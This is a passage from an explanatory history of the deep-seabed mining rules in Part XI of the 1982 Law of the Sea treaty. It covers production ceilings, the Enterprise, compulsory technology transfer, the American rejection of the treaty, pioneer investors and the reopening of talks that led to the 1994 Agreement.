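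A week later the Secretariat produced the calculations. If mining began in 1987 and miners used the whole nickel ceiling, they would also produce between 20,900 and 27,900 tons of cobalt that year, or 70 to 94 per cent of world consumption in 1979. Zambia and Zaire alone expected to produce 33,000 tons a year. On one set of assumptions, with nickel consumption growing by 3 per cent a year and cobalt consumption by 2.3 per cent, seabed mines would have been allowed to produce 56,800 tons of cobalt by 2003, more than the 53,000 tons the whole world would use.

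Gabon, Zaire, Zambia and Zimbabwe had already proposed a remedy in April 1981. The Authority would calculate a second limit from cobalt consumption, convert it into nickel, and set the ceiling halfway between this figure and the nickel-based limit. In 1987 this would have cut the nickel ceiling by about two fifths, to between 105,400 and 111,900 tons, and cobalt output to between 12,900 and 16,300 tons. Even this reduced cobalt output was around half of world cobalt consumption in 1979. The conference kept the formula based on nickel alone.

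These figures are the maximum the rules would permit, not forecasts. The Secretariat noted published doubts about whether seabed mines could compete on cost with some land mines. If they could not, the ceiling would never have been reached. The calculations show that an exporter's protection depended on how closely its metal followed the nickel market, not on how poor the country was.

### Compensation for land-based producers

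Article 151 provided compensation for harm that the ceiling did not prevent. Only developing countries could claim it, so Canada could not. A country would have to show that seabed mining had reduced the price or export volume of a metal, seriously damaging its export earnings or its economy. The Assembly would set up the system on the Council's recommendation, with advice from an Economic Planning Commission of 15 experts, at least two of them from developing countries that depended on these exports. The Council's recommendation needed a two-thirds majority, not the consensus required for the rules on sharing.

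Proving that seabed mining had caused a fall in prices would have been difficult. The United Nations report proposed comparing each country's position with a hypothetical world without seabed mining, but economists disagreed about how the markets worked. One method suggested that demand for cobalt barely responded to price, while another suggested that it responded strongly. Cobalt had also just risen to $50 a pound in 1979 and fallen back to $17.50 without any seabed mining. A government claiming compensation for a later fall in price would have had to separate the effect of seabed mining from swings of that size.

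The treaty provided for a compensation fund but left the Commission to recommend where the money would come from. The miners' payments were one possibility, since article 173 listed compensation among their uses, but they could not have covered a large loss. Zaire earned about $332 million from cobalt in 1980. If seabed mining had cut that by a third, replacing the loss would have taken the early payments of more than seven mines like the hypothetical one, and the production ceiling allowed fewer than five.

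## The 1982 rules on the Enterprise and compulsory technology transfer

The drafters of UNCLOS intended the Enterprise to involve poorer states in the mining itself, beyond the money they would have received from royalties and compensation. The Enterprise needed a site, capital and machinery, so UNCLOS required contractors to provide the site and, if necessary, sell the machinery, and governments to provide the capital. The 1994 Agreement later ended the duties on machinery and capital, as the International Seabed Authority notes in its legislative history.

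### Two mines in every application

Kissinger's two-site rule became Annex III, article 8, of the treaty. An applicant's area had to be large and rich enough for two mines, though it did not have to be in one piece. Only the Enterprise and applicants for sites already reserved were exempt. The applicant divided the area into two parts of equal estimated value and gave the Authority all its data on both. For nodules, this meant maps, samples, and figures for their abundance and metal content. The Authority had 45 days to choose the part it would reserve, or 90 if it asked an independent expert whether the data were complete. The reservation took effect when the applicant signed its contract for the other part.

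The rule gave applicants a reason to offer halves of equal value only if the Authority knew as much about the site as they did. An applicant that withheld some of its samples could have divided the site so that the worse half looked better on paper. The expert was the main safeguard against this, but an expert can more easily spot a gap in the data than a survey that the applicant never disclosed.

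The Enterprise had the first claim on every reserved area, and the Authority could give it the survey data even if they were commercially confidential. It had no deadline for deciding whether to mine a site unless a developing state announced that it wanted the site. The Enterprise then had to answer within a reasonable time. If it declined, the developing state could apply, and so could a company that the state sponsored and that it or another developing state effectively controlled. The Enterprise could also mine the site in a joint venture with an experienced company, but it had to offer developing states and their nationals a chance to take part.

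Other rules kept the private side from getting too far ahead. Whenever fewer reserved sites than other sites were in production, applicants for reserved sites had priority for nickel authorizations. The Authority would also normally refuse a nodule application if the sponsoring state's existing sites, together with either half of the new one, covered more than 30 per cent of a circle of 400,000 square kilometres around that half.

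### The Enterprise's structure and funding

The United Nations' *Annex IV. Statute of the Enterprise* describes something close to a state-owned mining company, with all the Authority's members as its owners. The Assembly would elect a board of 15 people for four-year terms, who would serve in a personal capacity and could not take instructions from any government. The Assembly would also elect a director-general for up to five years, on the board's nomination and the Council's recommendation. The board would run the business, but it would have to follow the Council's directives and get the Council's approval for every mining plan and for its total borrowing.

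The statute required the Enterprise to follow "sound commercial principles". The Enterprise would invite tenders for equipment and choose the best combination of quality, price and delivery time. It could favour suppliers from developing countries only when bids were equally good. It also had to sell its metals without non-commercial discounts, so it could not supply poor countries cheaply. Those countries would benefit from its profits and from the experience of taking part.

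The 1982 terms were more generous to the Enterprise than the equal conditions Kissinger had wanted. For up to ten years after it began commercial production, the Enterprise would pay the Authority nothing and keep all its net income. The hypothetical mine that paid $15 million a year under the charge-only scheme would have saved $150 million over the full ten years. Governments could also give the Enterprise special incentives without offering them to its competitors.

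The Enterprise's largest advantage was the funding of its first mine. Under Annex IV, article 11, the Enterprise would receive enough money to explore and exploit one site, to transport, process and sell the metals, and to cover its initial administrative costs. All the treaty's members would together lend half of this sum, interest-free, with shares based on their contributions to the UN budget. The Enterprise would borrow the other half, and members would guarantee that debt in the same shares.

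If the mine cost $1.2 billion, as in the earlier example, governments would have lent $600 million and guaranteed another $600 million. A state responsible for a tenth of the total would have lent $60 million and promised up to $60 million more if the Enterprise defaulted. At the 10 per cent interest rate that the treaty used in its revenue rules, the interest-free loans would have saved the Enterprise about $60 million a year, a large sum compared with the imaginary company's net proceeds of $100 million in an ordinary early year.

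A 1976 United Nations note on financing the Enterprise had listed voluntary contributions among the sources. The final statute kept them but did not rely on them to fund the first mine. Within 60 days of the treaty's entry into force, each member had to deposit irrevocable promissory notes for its share of the loans to the Enterprise. The Enterprise would cash the notes as it needed the money. It would repay commercial lenders first and governments later, on a schedule the Assembly would set.

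The plan had two weak points. The treaty left the sum for a Preparatory Commission to set, and only members had to pay. The scale of contributions put most of the cost on a few rich countries, so there would be a large gap if any of them stayed out. The Assembly could close such a gap only by consensus, and any member could refuse to pay more. Governments also promised to finance only one mine. For a second, the Enterprise would need its own income, further loans or a share of the Authority's revenue.

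### What contractors had to promise

Even with funding, the Enterprise could not mine unless someone sold it the equipment. Governments agreed that it should normally buy on the market, like any other miner. According to *The Transfer of Technology under the Implementation Agreement* (Stoll, 1995), the industrial states at first saw no need for further rules. States without the technology suspected that the companies controlling it would withhold it from the Enterprise as a competitor, and Annex III, article 5, was written in response.

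The 1982 rules defined technology as the specialised equipment and know-how needed to assemble, maintain and operate a working system, including manuals, designs, training and technical advice. The definition also included the non-exclusive legal right to use them. Because the right was non-exclusive, a contractor that supplied the Enterprise could keep using its own technology and license it to others.

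On the usual reading, which Stoll shares, the duty to transfer technology covered mining but not transport or processing. The Enterprise's statute supports this reading, because it lists transporting, processing and marketing separately from "activities in the Area". For the imaginary mine, the duty would have covered technology for only a quarter of the investment. But a later paragraph of the article, on the duties of states, mentions technology for "recovery and processing", and a government could have argued that this paragraph went further.

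Each applicant first had to give the Authority a general description of its equipment and methods, which did not have to include trade secrets, and say where the technology was available. The applicant later had to report any substantial innovation.

The main duty, included in every contract, required the contractor to make the technology it was using on its site available to the Enterprise whenever the Authority requested it, provided that the contractor had the legal right to transfer it. The Enterprise would pay for the technology on "fair and reasonable commercial terms and conditions", usually under a licence negotiated with the contractor. This wording ruled out the free transfer that some participants in the conference had originally demanded.

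The Authority could invoke the promise only if the Enterprise found that it could not obtain the technology, or an equally efficient and useful alternative, on the open market on fair and reasonable commercial terms. The Enterprise therefore could not insist on a particular company's design, but it did not have to accept an inferior one.

A mining company might use pumps or instruments that belonged to someone else. If these were not generally available on the open market, the contractor had further duties:

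- It had to get the owner's written assurance that it would supply the Enterprise on fair and reasonable commercial terms if the Authority asked. Without that assurance, the contractor could not use the technology itself.
- If the Enterprise asked, the contractor had to acquire the legal right to transfer the technology, as long as this did not cost it much.
- If the Enterprise preferred to negotiate with the owner directly, the contractor had to help.

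The drafters also foresaw that a company might leave its patents with a sister firm and claim it had nothing to transfer. A close corporate relationship with the owner would count in judging whether the contractor had done everything feasible to get the rights. If the contractor controlled the owner and still failed to get them, this would count against its next application.

The written assurance was probably the hardest of these duties to fulfil because it depended on suppliers that had no contract with the Authority and might have little interest in seabed mining. A supplier that earned most of its money elsewhere could refuse to sign, and the contractor would then lose the equipment. Mining companies expected many suppliers to refuse.

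Developing states that applied to mine a reserved area could also claim technology, under what lawyers called the Brazilian clause. They could use it only in the reserved half of the area that the contractor itself had offered, and the arrangement could not involve passing it to a third country. They could not claim it if the Enterprise had already requested or received technology from the same contractor.

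If the Enterprise still could not get the technology it needed to start in good time, the Council or the Assembly could convene the states that were mining or sponsoring miners, along with others that had access to the technology. These states had to take effective measures to make it available, again on fair and reasonable commercial terms, and each had to do everything feasible within its own legal system. Stoll thinks that in theory this could have included compulsory licences, in which a government overrides a patent owner's refusal, or even expropriation.

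Every contract had to include the contractor's promises on technology transfer until ten years after the Enterprise began commercial production. Developing states worried that private companies would keep improving their equipment after that and leave the Enterprise behind. Stoll replies that the Enterprise could have bought newer technology on the market, and that the Authority had a separate duty to foster its technical progress. Contractors worried that their own obligations would last too long, because the ten years did not begin until the Enterprise was producing. If the Enterprise took thirty years to open a mine, those obligations would last forty years.

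### Who would judge what was fair

The treaty used the phrase "fair and reasonable commercial terms and conditions" both for the price and for the test of whether the contractor had to sell. The Enterprise, as the buyer, made the initial finding that it could not get the technology on such terms on the open market. Legal writers thought that it had to try in good faith to buy it there first, and a contractor that disagreed with the finding could take the matter to compulsory dispute settlement.

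If the two sides disagreed about the price, either could go to binding commercial arbitration, normally under the rules of the UN's commission on trade law. The arbitrators would decide only whether the contractor's offer was within the range of fair and reasonable terms. If it was not, the contractor had 45 days to improve it before the Authority could fine the contractor or suspend or end the contract. A contractor could therefore begin with a high offer and risk little more than delay.

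If a contractor had bought equipment from a supplier, the price it paid would have given arbitrators some guidance. For equipment the contractor had developed itself, there might have been no earlier sale to compare, and no commercial mine had shown what the equipment could earn.

Stoll describes two ways to understand the phrase. One treats article 5 as a remedy for market failure, like the competition and patent laws that let many countries make a company license its technology if it abuses its position. On this view, a fair price is what an ordinary licence would cost. But competition law acts against the company that misused its power, while article 5 required contractors and their governments to make up for the refusal of any owner of suitable technology, even if they had refused nothing themselves.

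The alternative is to treat the article as a claim to preferential treatment. Contractors and their sponsors would owe special help to states that wanted to mine, and a fair price would take account of those states' interest in taking part and be lower than the market price. Companies on the open market would have no reason to sell at that price. The Enterprise would therefore nearly always find that it could not buy the technology there at a fair price, and contractors would have to supply most of it, which Stoll calls a subsidy.

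Suppose a licence for a pumping system cost $40 million on the open market. If that price was fair, the Enterprise could buy the licence but could not force a contractor to supply one. If a fair price for the Enterprise was $25 million, it could say that nobody was offering fair terms and require a contractor to sell for $25 million, which is $15 million less than the contractor would receive in an ordinary sale.

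The 1982 wording fits the market interpretation better. The terms had to be "commercial", the test referred to the open market, and commercial arbitrators would settle disputes about price. But legal scholars disagreed about whether the word "commercial" excluded preferential prices, and a company planning a billion-dollar mine could not be sure which view an arbitrator would take.

The American delegation tried to reduce the uncertainty with an informal list of terms normal in commercial licences. Under these terms, the price could reflect the cost of developing the technology (including failed projects), the owner's risk, the Enterprise's expected benefits and a reasonable profit. The Enterprise would use the technology only on the seabed, keep it secret and return any improvements royalty-free. Because the list stayed informal, it did not bind arbitrators.

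Secrecy also affected the price. Developing states could not pass the technology to third countries, but article 5 did not expressly forbid the Enterprise from doing so. Stoll reports that lawyers saw this as a loophole. A company that licenses its technology usually keeps control of it and charges a percentage of the licensee's sales. If it expects to lose control, it will want a price closer to the technology's full value. This is probably why many proposals for calculating a fair price started from the total cost of research and development.

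Blair (1982), a patents executive at the American company Itek who advised the US delegation, objected in *Law of the Sea Treaty* that contractors would have to license their technology to a competitor. He also feared that governments would put similar clauses into other UN agreements. This fear was reasonable, since developing states were then seeking a general code of conduct on technology transfer, and some negotiators saw the seabed rules as a model for it.

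Blair describes a compromise that eleven smaller developed countries proposed in the last two months of the negotiations. A contractor that had never licensed its technology could refuse to license it to the Enterprise, but if it had licensed the technology to someone else, the Enterprise would be entitled to terms at least as good. According to Blair, the United States and some other countries thought they could accept this with a few changes.

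The proposal would have made pricing much easier, because an existing licence would show what a willing buyer had paid. But a contractor could have avoided the duty by not licensing its technology to anyone, and developing states wanted the rule mainly for companies that did not share their technology. The conference did not adopt the proposal.

### Whether anyone could compel know-how

An arbitrator can order a company to grant a licence and hand over its manuals, but it is much harder to make the company's engineers teach well. Article 5 included training and technical advice, and the Authority could suspend a contract if the contractor broke its promises. Suspension would be a serious threat to a company with a working mine, but the Authority would first have to prove that poor teaching breached the contract and was not an honest failure.

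This was a real difficulty, because a seabed mine requires expertise as well as equipment. In a 1980 study for the US Bureau of Mines, Science Applications, an American research company, distinguished between components, which suppliers sold as packages, and the ability to design, combine and run a whole system, which only a small number of skilled people had. That ability was probably what the Enterprise would have lacked most.

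The same study suggested that the Enterprise might not have needed compulsory technology transfer. It listed 34 companies, from developed and developing countries, that could design complete systems, and found no reason why the Enterprise could not compete if it went about it properly. In 1978 the company had also found that trade secrets in the industry normally lasted less than ten years, and often only five or six. Any competent investor willing to spend a similar amount could develop the same technology. India was already buying survey ships from Europe without relying on article 5.

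These findings are somewhat uncertain because nobody could yet sell a proven system. If they were right, the Enterprise could usually have bought the technology it needed, and under the market interpretation contractors would rarely have had to supply it. Contractors' fears were more justified if arbitrators might award preferential prices.

Joint ventures could give the Enterprise know-how without forcing anyone to share it. The treaty allowed the Authority to offer contractors financial incentives to form joint ventures with the Enterprise, and the partners would settle the transfer of technology in their own agreement. A company with a share in the profits would have a reason to train the Enterprise's staff properly, but it first had to want the Enterprise as a partner.

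### The security exception

Some of the equipment, including instruments that kept a ship in position over a site or mapped the shape of the seabed, also had military uses. American law restricted exports of sensitive technology. Article 302, which applies to the whole of UNCLOS, allows a state to withhold information if disclosing it would be "contrary to the essential interests of its security". Other states keep their right to use the treaty's dispute procedures.

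The exception in article 302 would have helped a government that the Council or the Assembly had asked to make technology available. It was less clearly useful to companies, because it refers to the duties of states and to information, not to private contracts or machinery. Article 5 itself gave some protection to a contractor under an export ban, because it covered only technology the contractor was legally entitled to transfer. But if the ban applied to the contractor's supplier, the supplier might be unable to give the written assurance. On a literal reading, the contractor would then have had to mine without the equipment, and article 302 did not clearly release it from that rule.

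## Why the United States rejected the treaty, 1980 to 1990

American mining companies disliked the draft rules long before the conference ended, and they had asked Congress for a separate law. In June 1980 President Carter signed the *Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act* (U.S. Congress, 1980). The Act is still in force, and DLA Piper's *Deep sea mining uncovered part three* (2025) describes The Metals Company's 2025 application under it.

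### A temporary American mining law

The Act let NOAA issue licences to explore for nodules and permits to mine them. Only US citizens, American companies and foreign companies under American control could apply. A licence gave its holder sole rights to a site and, if the holder still qualified, a permit to mine there later. But the United States claimed no sovereignty over the seabed, so these rights bound only other Americans and companies from "reciprocating states", countries that had similar laws and agreed to recognise American licences.

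Congress took the view that deep-seabed mining, like fishing, was a freedom of the high seas. It acknowledged that the United States had voted for the 1970 declaration on common heritage, but said the country had expected a treaty to define "common heritage."

The Act was a stopgap whose first stated purpose was to encourage a successful treaty. Once the United States joined one, only the parts of the Act consistent with it would remain in force. The Act barred commercial mining before 1 January 1988, which gave negotiators more than seven years. Congress also set conditions for joining. The treaty had to assure Americans access to the minerals on reasonable terms and let those who had already started work continue without ruinous new costs.

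The Act also provided for sharing revenue. Miners would pay a tax of 3.75 per cent on an "imputed value", which Congress set at 20 per cent of the metals' market value, so the tax came to 0.75 per cent of market value. The hypothetical mine with $300 million in sales would have paid $2.25 million a year, compared with $15 million under the treaty's charge-only scheme. The money would go into a Deep Seabed Revenue Sharing Trust Fund. If the United States joined a revenue-sharing treaty within ten years, Congress could use the fund to pay the American contributions. Otherwise, it could spend the money for any purpose.

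American law thus allowed for the possibility that other countries had a claim to some of the proceeds, but only at a low rate and through a treaty that the United States approved. Nobody paid the tax because no mining took place. Congress repealed it in 1997, according to the U.S. Code.

### The review and the vote

Ronald Reagan's advisers thought the earlier American delegations had conceded far too much. According to Galindo, a task force told him in December 1980, a month before he took office, that the draft treaty would help the Soviet Union and hurt the United States. The task force wanted free access to the seabed and no production controls. In March 1981, days before the conference's next session, the State Department announced that it would try to stop the talks from finishing that year. The administration also replaced much of the delegation.

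Other governments had thought the treaty was nearly finished. Alvaro de Soto of Peru, who spoke for the Group of 77, the developing states' bloc, said at a symposium in Berkeley in February 1982 that delegates had been close to a final agreement in the summer of 1980. *Perspectives on U.S. Policy Toward the Law of the Sea* (Buderi and Caron 1985) contains the speeches from that meeting, where the American negotiators and their opponents argued over the treaty point by point.

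The review ended with a list of conditions. Reagan (1982), in *Statement on United States Participation in the Third United Nations Conference*, announced on 29 January that the United States would return to the talks and support ratification of a treaty that met six objectives:

1. It would not deter the development of seabed minerals.
2. It would assure access for qualified miners and prevent the Enterprise from gaining a monopoly.
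3. It would give states a say that reflected their interests and financial contributions.
4. It would not allow amendments to take effect without the approval of participating states, which in the American case included the Senate's.
5. It would not set other undesirable precedents for international organisations.
6. It would be likely to win the Senate's consent, so it should not contain compulsory technology transfer or let national liberation movements take part and receive money.

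At the final session that spring, the Americans turned these objectives into draft articles, which delegates called the Green Book. The Group of 77 saw it as an attack on the parallel system, which the United States had proposed. Eleven smaller industrial states, including Canada, Australia and Norway, offered a compromise, but Washington judged that it fell short of the six objectives. Developing states made some late concessions.

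The conference had always tried to decide by consensus. On 30 April 1982 the United States asked for a vote, and the treaty passed by 130 to 4, with 17 abstentions. The United States, Israel, Turkey and Venezuela voted against it. Israel objected that the revenue might reach groups such as the Palestine Liberation Organisation. Britain, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and most of the Soviet bloc were among those that abstained.

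Reagan announced on 9 July 1982 that the United States would not sign the treaty. He pointed out that the countries voting no or abstaining produced more than 60 per cent of the world's output and paid more than 60 per cent of the UN's budget (Reagan Library, 1982). Those countries included the Soviet Union, which signed in December. Reagan described most of the treaty, including the rules on navigation, as consistent with American interests, but he objected to Part XI.

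### Technology and production limits

James Malone, who led the American delegation, called the technology clause in Annex III, article 5, a "forced sale" of one of his country's greatest assets. He shared Blair's fear that the clause would set a precedent for other agreements. Stoll notes that both sides understood it as the essence of the New International Economic Order. This explains why a clause that might rarely have applied caused so much anger.

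Engo, who chaired the seabed committee, thought the quarrel over technology transfer made little sense on either side. Companies had told him they expected to sell their equipment to recover its cost. If so, the Enterprise would not need to compel sales, and the industrial states had little reason to fear its power to do so. Van Dyke and Teichmann (1984) asked in *Transfer of Seabed Mining Technology* whether the transfer clause should keep the United States out of the treaty, and found the duty it imposed more limited than its critics had suggested.

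The legal limits on the duty support that view, especially the requirement that the Enterprise try the open market first. But the objection to the principle remains, as does some commercial risk. GAO's *Impediments to U.S. Involvement in Deep Ocean Mining Can Be Overcome* (1982) took a middle position, advising Congress to insist on adequate payment and safeguards against disclosure, which would have meant amending the clause instead of deleting it.

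The production ceiling in article 151 conflicted more clearly with American interests. The United States bought most of its nickel and cobalt abroad, so it gained nothing from a rule that kept cheap supplies off the market. Leigh Ratiner, an adviser to Malone, added a strategic argument at Berkeley. Steelmakers need manganese, and he expected most of the world's ore to be in South Africa and the Soviet Union after the 1990s. He thought it foolish to let an organisation in which rival producers had great influence control the alternative supply.

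De Soto replied that fears of a minerals cartel were unfounded. He had tried for years to organise one for copper and failed, and he thought the other seabed metals were even less promising because developed countries produced so much of them. The mining companies' plans also weakened Ratiner's argument. GAO found that the companies intended to recover the nickel, copper and cobalt and dispose of the manganese, so lifting the ceiling would not have helped American steel unless those plans changed.

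These replies do not refute the economic objection. GAO concluded that the ceiling would be cumbersome and might discourage investment, although it thought developing countries' economies should be protected by other means.

### Seats, votes and amendments

Malone complained that the United States might pay the largest share of the bills and still have no seat on the Council. Article 161 of the draft reserved seats for large consumers of the metals as a group, but not for any particular country. According to Ratiner, socialist states were sure of three of the 36 seats. He put the American share of the Enterprise's funding at 25 per cent. For a $1.2 billion mine, the United States would have had to lend $150 million without interest and guarantee another $150 million, to help a competitor of American companies.

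The final text partly met this objection by giving a seat to the largest consumer of the metals, in practice the United States. But the seat did not come with a veto. The 1982 rules required a two-thirds majority for some decisions, three-quarters for others and consensus for the most sensitive. If all 36 members voted, the United States would need nine allies to block a three-quarters decision and twelve to block a two-thirds decision.

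Engo thought the consensus rule already covered what mattered most to the United States. If the Authority's technical commission recommended a company's application, only a consensus of the Council could reject it. The consensus rule for sharing benefits also let any member stop payments to liberation movements. These protections were substantial, but if the commission turned down an application, the Council could approve it only by a three-quarters majority.

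The United States wanted the power to push decisions through as well as block them. Malone asked for "affirmative and defensive influence" for any nation with a vital stake. De Soto objected that a state with both kinds of influence could impose any rule it wanted and block any it disliked. Engo defended the draft by pointing to the UN Security Council, where he thought permanent members had abused their vetoes.

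The review conference in article 155, due fifteen years after mining began, was harder to defend. If it had not agreed on a mining system within five years, two-thirds of the members under the draft, or three-quarters under the final text, could adopt amendments that bound every member. With the three-quarters rule, 113 of 150 members could have rewritten the system for the other 37. A state that disagreed could withdraw, but Malone considered withdrawal unacceptable for a country whose companies had invested heavily.

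Engo replied that amendments would go to national governments for ratification, so each legislature could accept or reject them. This did not answer the objection, because an amendment would eventually bind even states whose legislatures had rejected it. His better argument was that a consensus rule would let a few industrial states keep the parallel system indefinitely, even if it had failed. Developing states had accepted that system in 1976 partly because they could review it later.

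The final text also protected existing contracts from such amendments. If mining had begun in 1990, the conference would have met in 2005, and no amendment could have taken effect before about 2011. By then, a company would have had a good chance of earning back its first investment. But the Senate would still have been consenting to changes it had not seen. GAO, which dismissed several of the industry's other complaints as exaggerated or premature, advised Congress to insist that the conference could not fundamentally change the terms of access.

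### Whether a better deal was possible

Ratiner defended the administration in February, but by the summer he was criticizing it. In his *Foreign Affairs* article *The Law of the Sea: A Crossroads for American Foreign Policy* (1982), he argued that Washington had missed a chance at a much better treaty by bargaining too rigidly. An unnamed American negotiator quoted by Buderi and Caron went further, describing Washington's demand as one for "virtually autocratic ruling power" over the Authority.

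Developing states were still making concessions in April, on the review conference and the Council seat, which supports Ratiner's criticism. But they had also ruled out a major overhaul of the parallel system. A more flexible delegation would probably have obtained further limits on the technology clause, but would have been much less likely to remove the Enterprise or the production ceiling.

Some members of the administration may not have wanted a deal at all. Reagan wrote in his diary for 29 June 1982 that he would not sign "even without seabed mining provisions" (quoted in the Heritage Foundation's *Why Reagan Would Still Reject the Law of the Sea Treaty*). This contradicts his public promise in January to support a treaty that met his six objectives, but he wrote it two months after the vote, so it is weak evidence of what he would have accepted in March. Malone said in 1995 that the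 treaty's "collectivist and redistributionist provisions" had been at the core of the refusal (quoted in the Heritage Foundation's *Reagan and the Law of the Sea*).

Galindo also considers the American position mainly ideological, but notes that many developing states were pursuing an ideology of their own. The ideological and practical explanations are compatible, since an administration that opposed an international mining company on principle could also have good practical reasons to object to the review conference.

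### Pioneer investors

The conference also made an offer to companies that had already spent money on the seabed. Resolution II, which delegates adopted with the treaty, let "pioneer investors" secure a site before UNCLOS entered into force. It named France, India, Japan and the Soviet Union as pioneer investors, along with four private consortia whose members came from eight Western countries, including the United States. Developing states could also qualify.

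To register, a pioneer had to have spent at least $30 million on seabed mining, normally before 1983, and a state that had signed the treaty had to certify the spending. The pioneer received exclusive rights to explore an area of up to 150,000 square kilometres, and had to give back half of it in stages. Like any other applicant, it had to offer a second site for the Authority to reserve. Once UNCLOS was in force, the Authority had to approve the pioneer's plan of work if it met the treaty's requirements. Only the Enterprise would have priority over the pioneer for a production authorization.

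This priority met much of the American objection on access, at least for the first mines. In his July statement, Reagan therefore complained about access for "future" miners, who would not have it. According to Galindo, the Soviet bloc abstained in April because Resolution II gave most of the pioneer sites to Western countries.

A Preparatory Commission registered the first four pioneers in 1987, India first, then France, Japan and the Soviet Union. All four ventures had state backing, and none of the private consortia registered.

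### Mutual recognition outside the treaty

The private consortia relied on national laws instead. In 1984 NOAA gave four consortia licences to explore sites in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, each with an initial term of ten years, according to Watson Farley & Williams. One consortium had members from the United States, Canada, West Germany and Japan.

These licences were worth more if other mining countries respected them. The United States, Britain, France and West Germany reached a first agreement on overlapping claims in September 1982. In August 1984 they joined Belgium, Italy, Japan and the Netherlands in the Provisional Understanding Regarding Deep Seabed Matters. Each government agreed not to interfere with sites that the others had licensed. The understanding included no international authority, no Enterprise and no provision for developing countries.

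Supporters thought this was enough. UNCLOS Debate's *Don't Resurrect the Law of the Sea Treaty* argues that nodules are so plentiful, and the seabed so irregular, that developing a new site would cost a rival less than raiding an existing one. If so, miners had little need for recognition from countries without mining companies.

Molitor (1987), in *The Provisional Understanding Regarding Deep Seabed Matters*, thought the eight signatories had made a bad bargain. Their agreement could not bind the treaty's other signatories, and a court might one day rule against mining outside UNCLOS, a risk that would worry a company spending a billion dollars. Banks that financed seabed ventures had told GAO that they would not finance further development or mining without a satisfactory treaty, and did not consider an agreement among a few states a workable substitute. Malone himself had told a presidential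 advisory committee in November 1981 that the United States would probably have no seabed mining industry unless it joined a treaty.

Five of America's partners signed UNCLOS but did not ratify it in this period, while Britain and West Germany, like the United States, did not sign. In December 1982, members of the House of Lords asked why ministers expected to renegotiate the seabed rules in two years after eight years of failure (Hansard 1982). Ratiner had predicted at Berkeley that the Western allies would stay out if the United States did, and that the Soviet Union would then be unwilling to pay for the Enterprise. He was right about the result, since no major industrial state had ratified the treaty by the end of 1990.

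### Prices, forecasts and the consortia

In the mid-1970s, forecasters expected commercial mining by the mid-1980s. By February 1982, GAO was reporting that a full-scale operation would take at least ten more years and more than $1 billion. The mining companies had already spent hundreds of millions of dollars, but their investment had fallen sharply. A geologist quoted by Molitor wrote in 1986 that the consortia had cut their operations "to skeletal levels" or disbanded. He blamed weak metal markets and the uncertainty that followed the American refusal to sign.

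Nickel would have been a mine's main source of revenue. The table uses the World Bank's average annual prices, rounded and not adjusted for inflation, and assumes the UN model mine's output of 38,000 tons a year.

| Year | Nickel price per ton | Value of the mine's nickel |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | $6,500 | $247 million |
| 1982 | $4,800 | $182 million |
| 1986 | $3,900 | $148 million |
| 1988 | $13,800 | $524 million |
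| 1990 | $8,900 | $338 million |

Between 1980 and 1986, the mine would have lost about $100 million a year in nickel sales alone. High interest rates in the early 1980s also hurt a project that needed ten years of spending before it earned anything. Reagan admitted in his July 1982 statement that markets did not justify commercial mining and that nobody knew when they would.

The companies and their supporters in Congress blamed the treaty for the lack of mining. They had an interest in doing so, because they wanted it changed, but the banks' answers to GAO are better evidence that legal doubts made money harder to raise. The weakness of this explanation is that the American licence holders built no mine even without the rules the companies disliked. From 1984 they had no production ceiling, no duty to sell technology and only a tiny tax to pay, and seven other industrial states had agreed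 not to interfere with them. The pioneers inside the treaty built no mine either, although their governments could have paid for mining without persuading a bank.

Low prices were therefore probably enough to stop mining in the 1980s, whatever the rules. The law may have had more effect on how well prepared companies were for a recovery. The nickel price peaked in 1988, the first year in which the American Act allowed commercial mining, but by then most of the consortia had little capacity left to mine. Under a treaty that banks trusted, the consortia might have kept their engineers through the slump. To start mining, they would still have had to believe that the high price would last, and by 1990 it had fallen by more than a third.

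## What the 1994 Agreement changed and why

UNCLOS would enter into force a year after the sixtieth state ratified it. By 1990 more than 40 had done so, almost all of them developing countries. On 19 July 1990 the UN Secretary-General, Javier Pérez de Cuéllar, invited about 30 governments to an informal meeting on the seabed rules that had kept the industrial states out of the treaty. The talks lasted four years and produced the 1994 Agreement, which cancelled or replaced most of the 1982 rules on payments, production, technology and the Enterprise.

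### Why governments reopened Part XI

Developing states had spent years negotiating Part XI and could expect it to become law within a few years, but they agreed to reopen it, partly because seabed mining no longer looked lucrative. Pérez de Cuéllar told the first meeting of the talks that commercial mining had "receded into the next century", according to the International Seabed Authority's *Secretary-General's Informal Consultations on Outstanding Issues Relating to the Deep Seabed Mining* (2002), which collects the papers from the talks. Private investment had almost stopped, and state-run research was shrinking. Because nobody expected any mining income for decades, developing states gave up much less by making concessions on it.

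The treaty would also have been expensive to run without rich members. The countries that voted against it or abstained in 1982 paid more than 60 per cent of the UN budget, and UNCLOS based each member's share of the funding for the Enterprise's first mine on the UN scale. For a $1.2 billion mine, roughly $360 million of the $600 million in interest-free loans would have been missing without them. The shortfall would have been even larger because France and Japan had voted for the treaty but not ratified it.

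In the UN General Assembly's *100th Meeting* (1994), Kenya's delegate explained the choice to reopen the package deal. He said this was hard for a country that had already ratified it, but fewer than a third of states had ratified it, and only one of those was industrial. The Group of 77, the bloc of developing states, had offered as early as 1987 to talk to any interested country. The United States was sceptical when the consultations began, but took part.

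Economic opinion had also changed. The Cold War was ending in 1990, the Soviet Union broke up the following year, and many governments that had favoured state planning were turning to markets. An international state-owned mining company with guaranteed capital suited the ideas of 1974 much better than those of 1990. The UN General Assembly resolution adopting the *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI* (1994) lists "a growing reliance on market principles" as one reason for the changes.

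The campaign for technology transfer had also failed outside the law of the sea. Developing states had failed to secure a UN code of conduct on technology transfer, or a revision of the Paris Convention, an old patent treaty, that would have made it easier for them to override patents. Governments instead concluded the TRIPS agreement, signed in April 1994 as part of a world trade deal, which set minimum standards for protecting patents and other intellectual property. Stoll gives this reversal as one reason the compulsory rule was dropped, along with the industrial states' insistence and the declining commercial appeal of seabed mining. He adds that people may have worried less about access, since experts by then thought a buyer could find the equipment on the open market.

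### Four years of informal talks

In the first phase, from 1990 to 1992, the 30 or so governments identified nine problems: the costs to members, the Enterprise, decision-making, the review conference, technology transfer, the production ceiling, the compensation fund, the contractors' payments and the environment. Many were objections the Reagan administration had raised in 1981. The *Background Paper concerning the difficulties raised at the last Informal Consultation* (1991) treated the Enterprise and technology transfer as linked, which made sense because the main purpose of the transfer rule was to equip the Enterprise.

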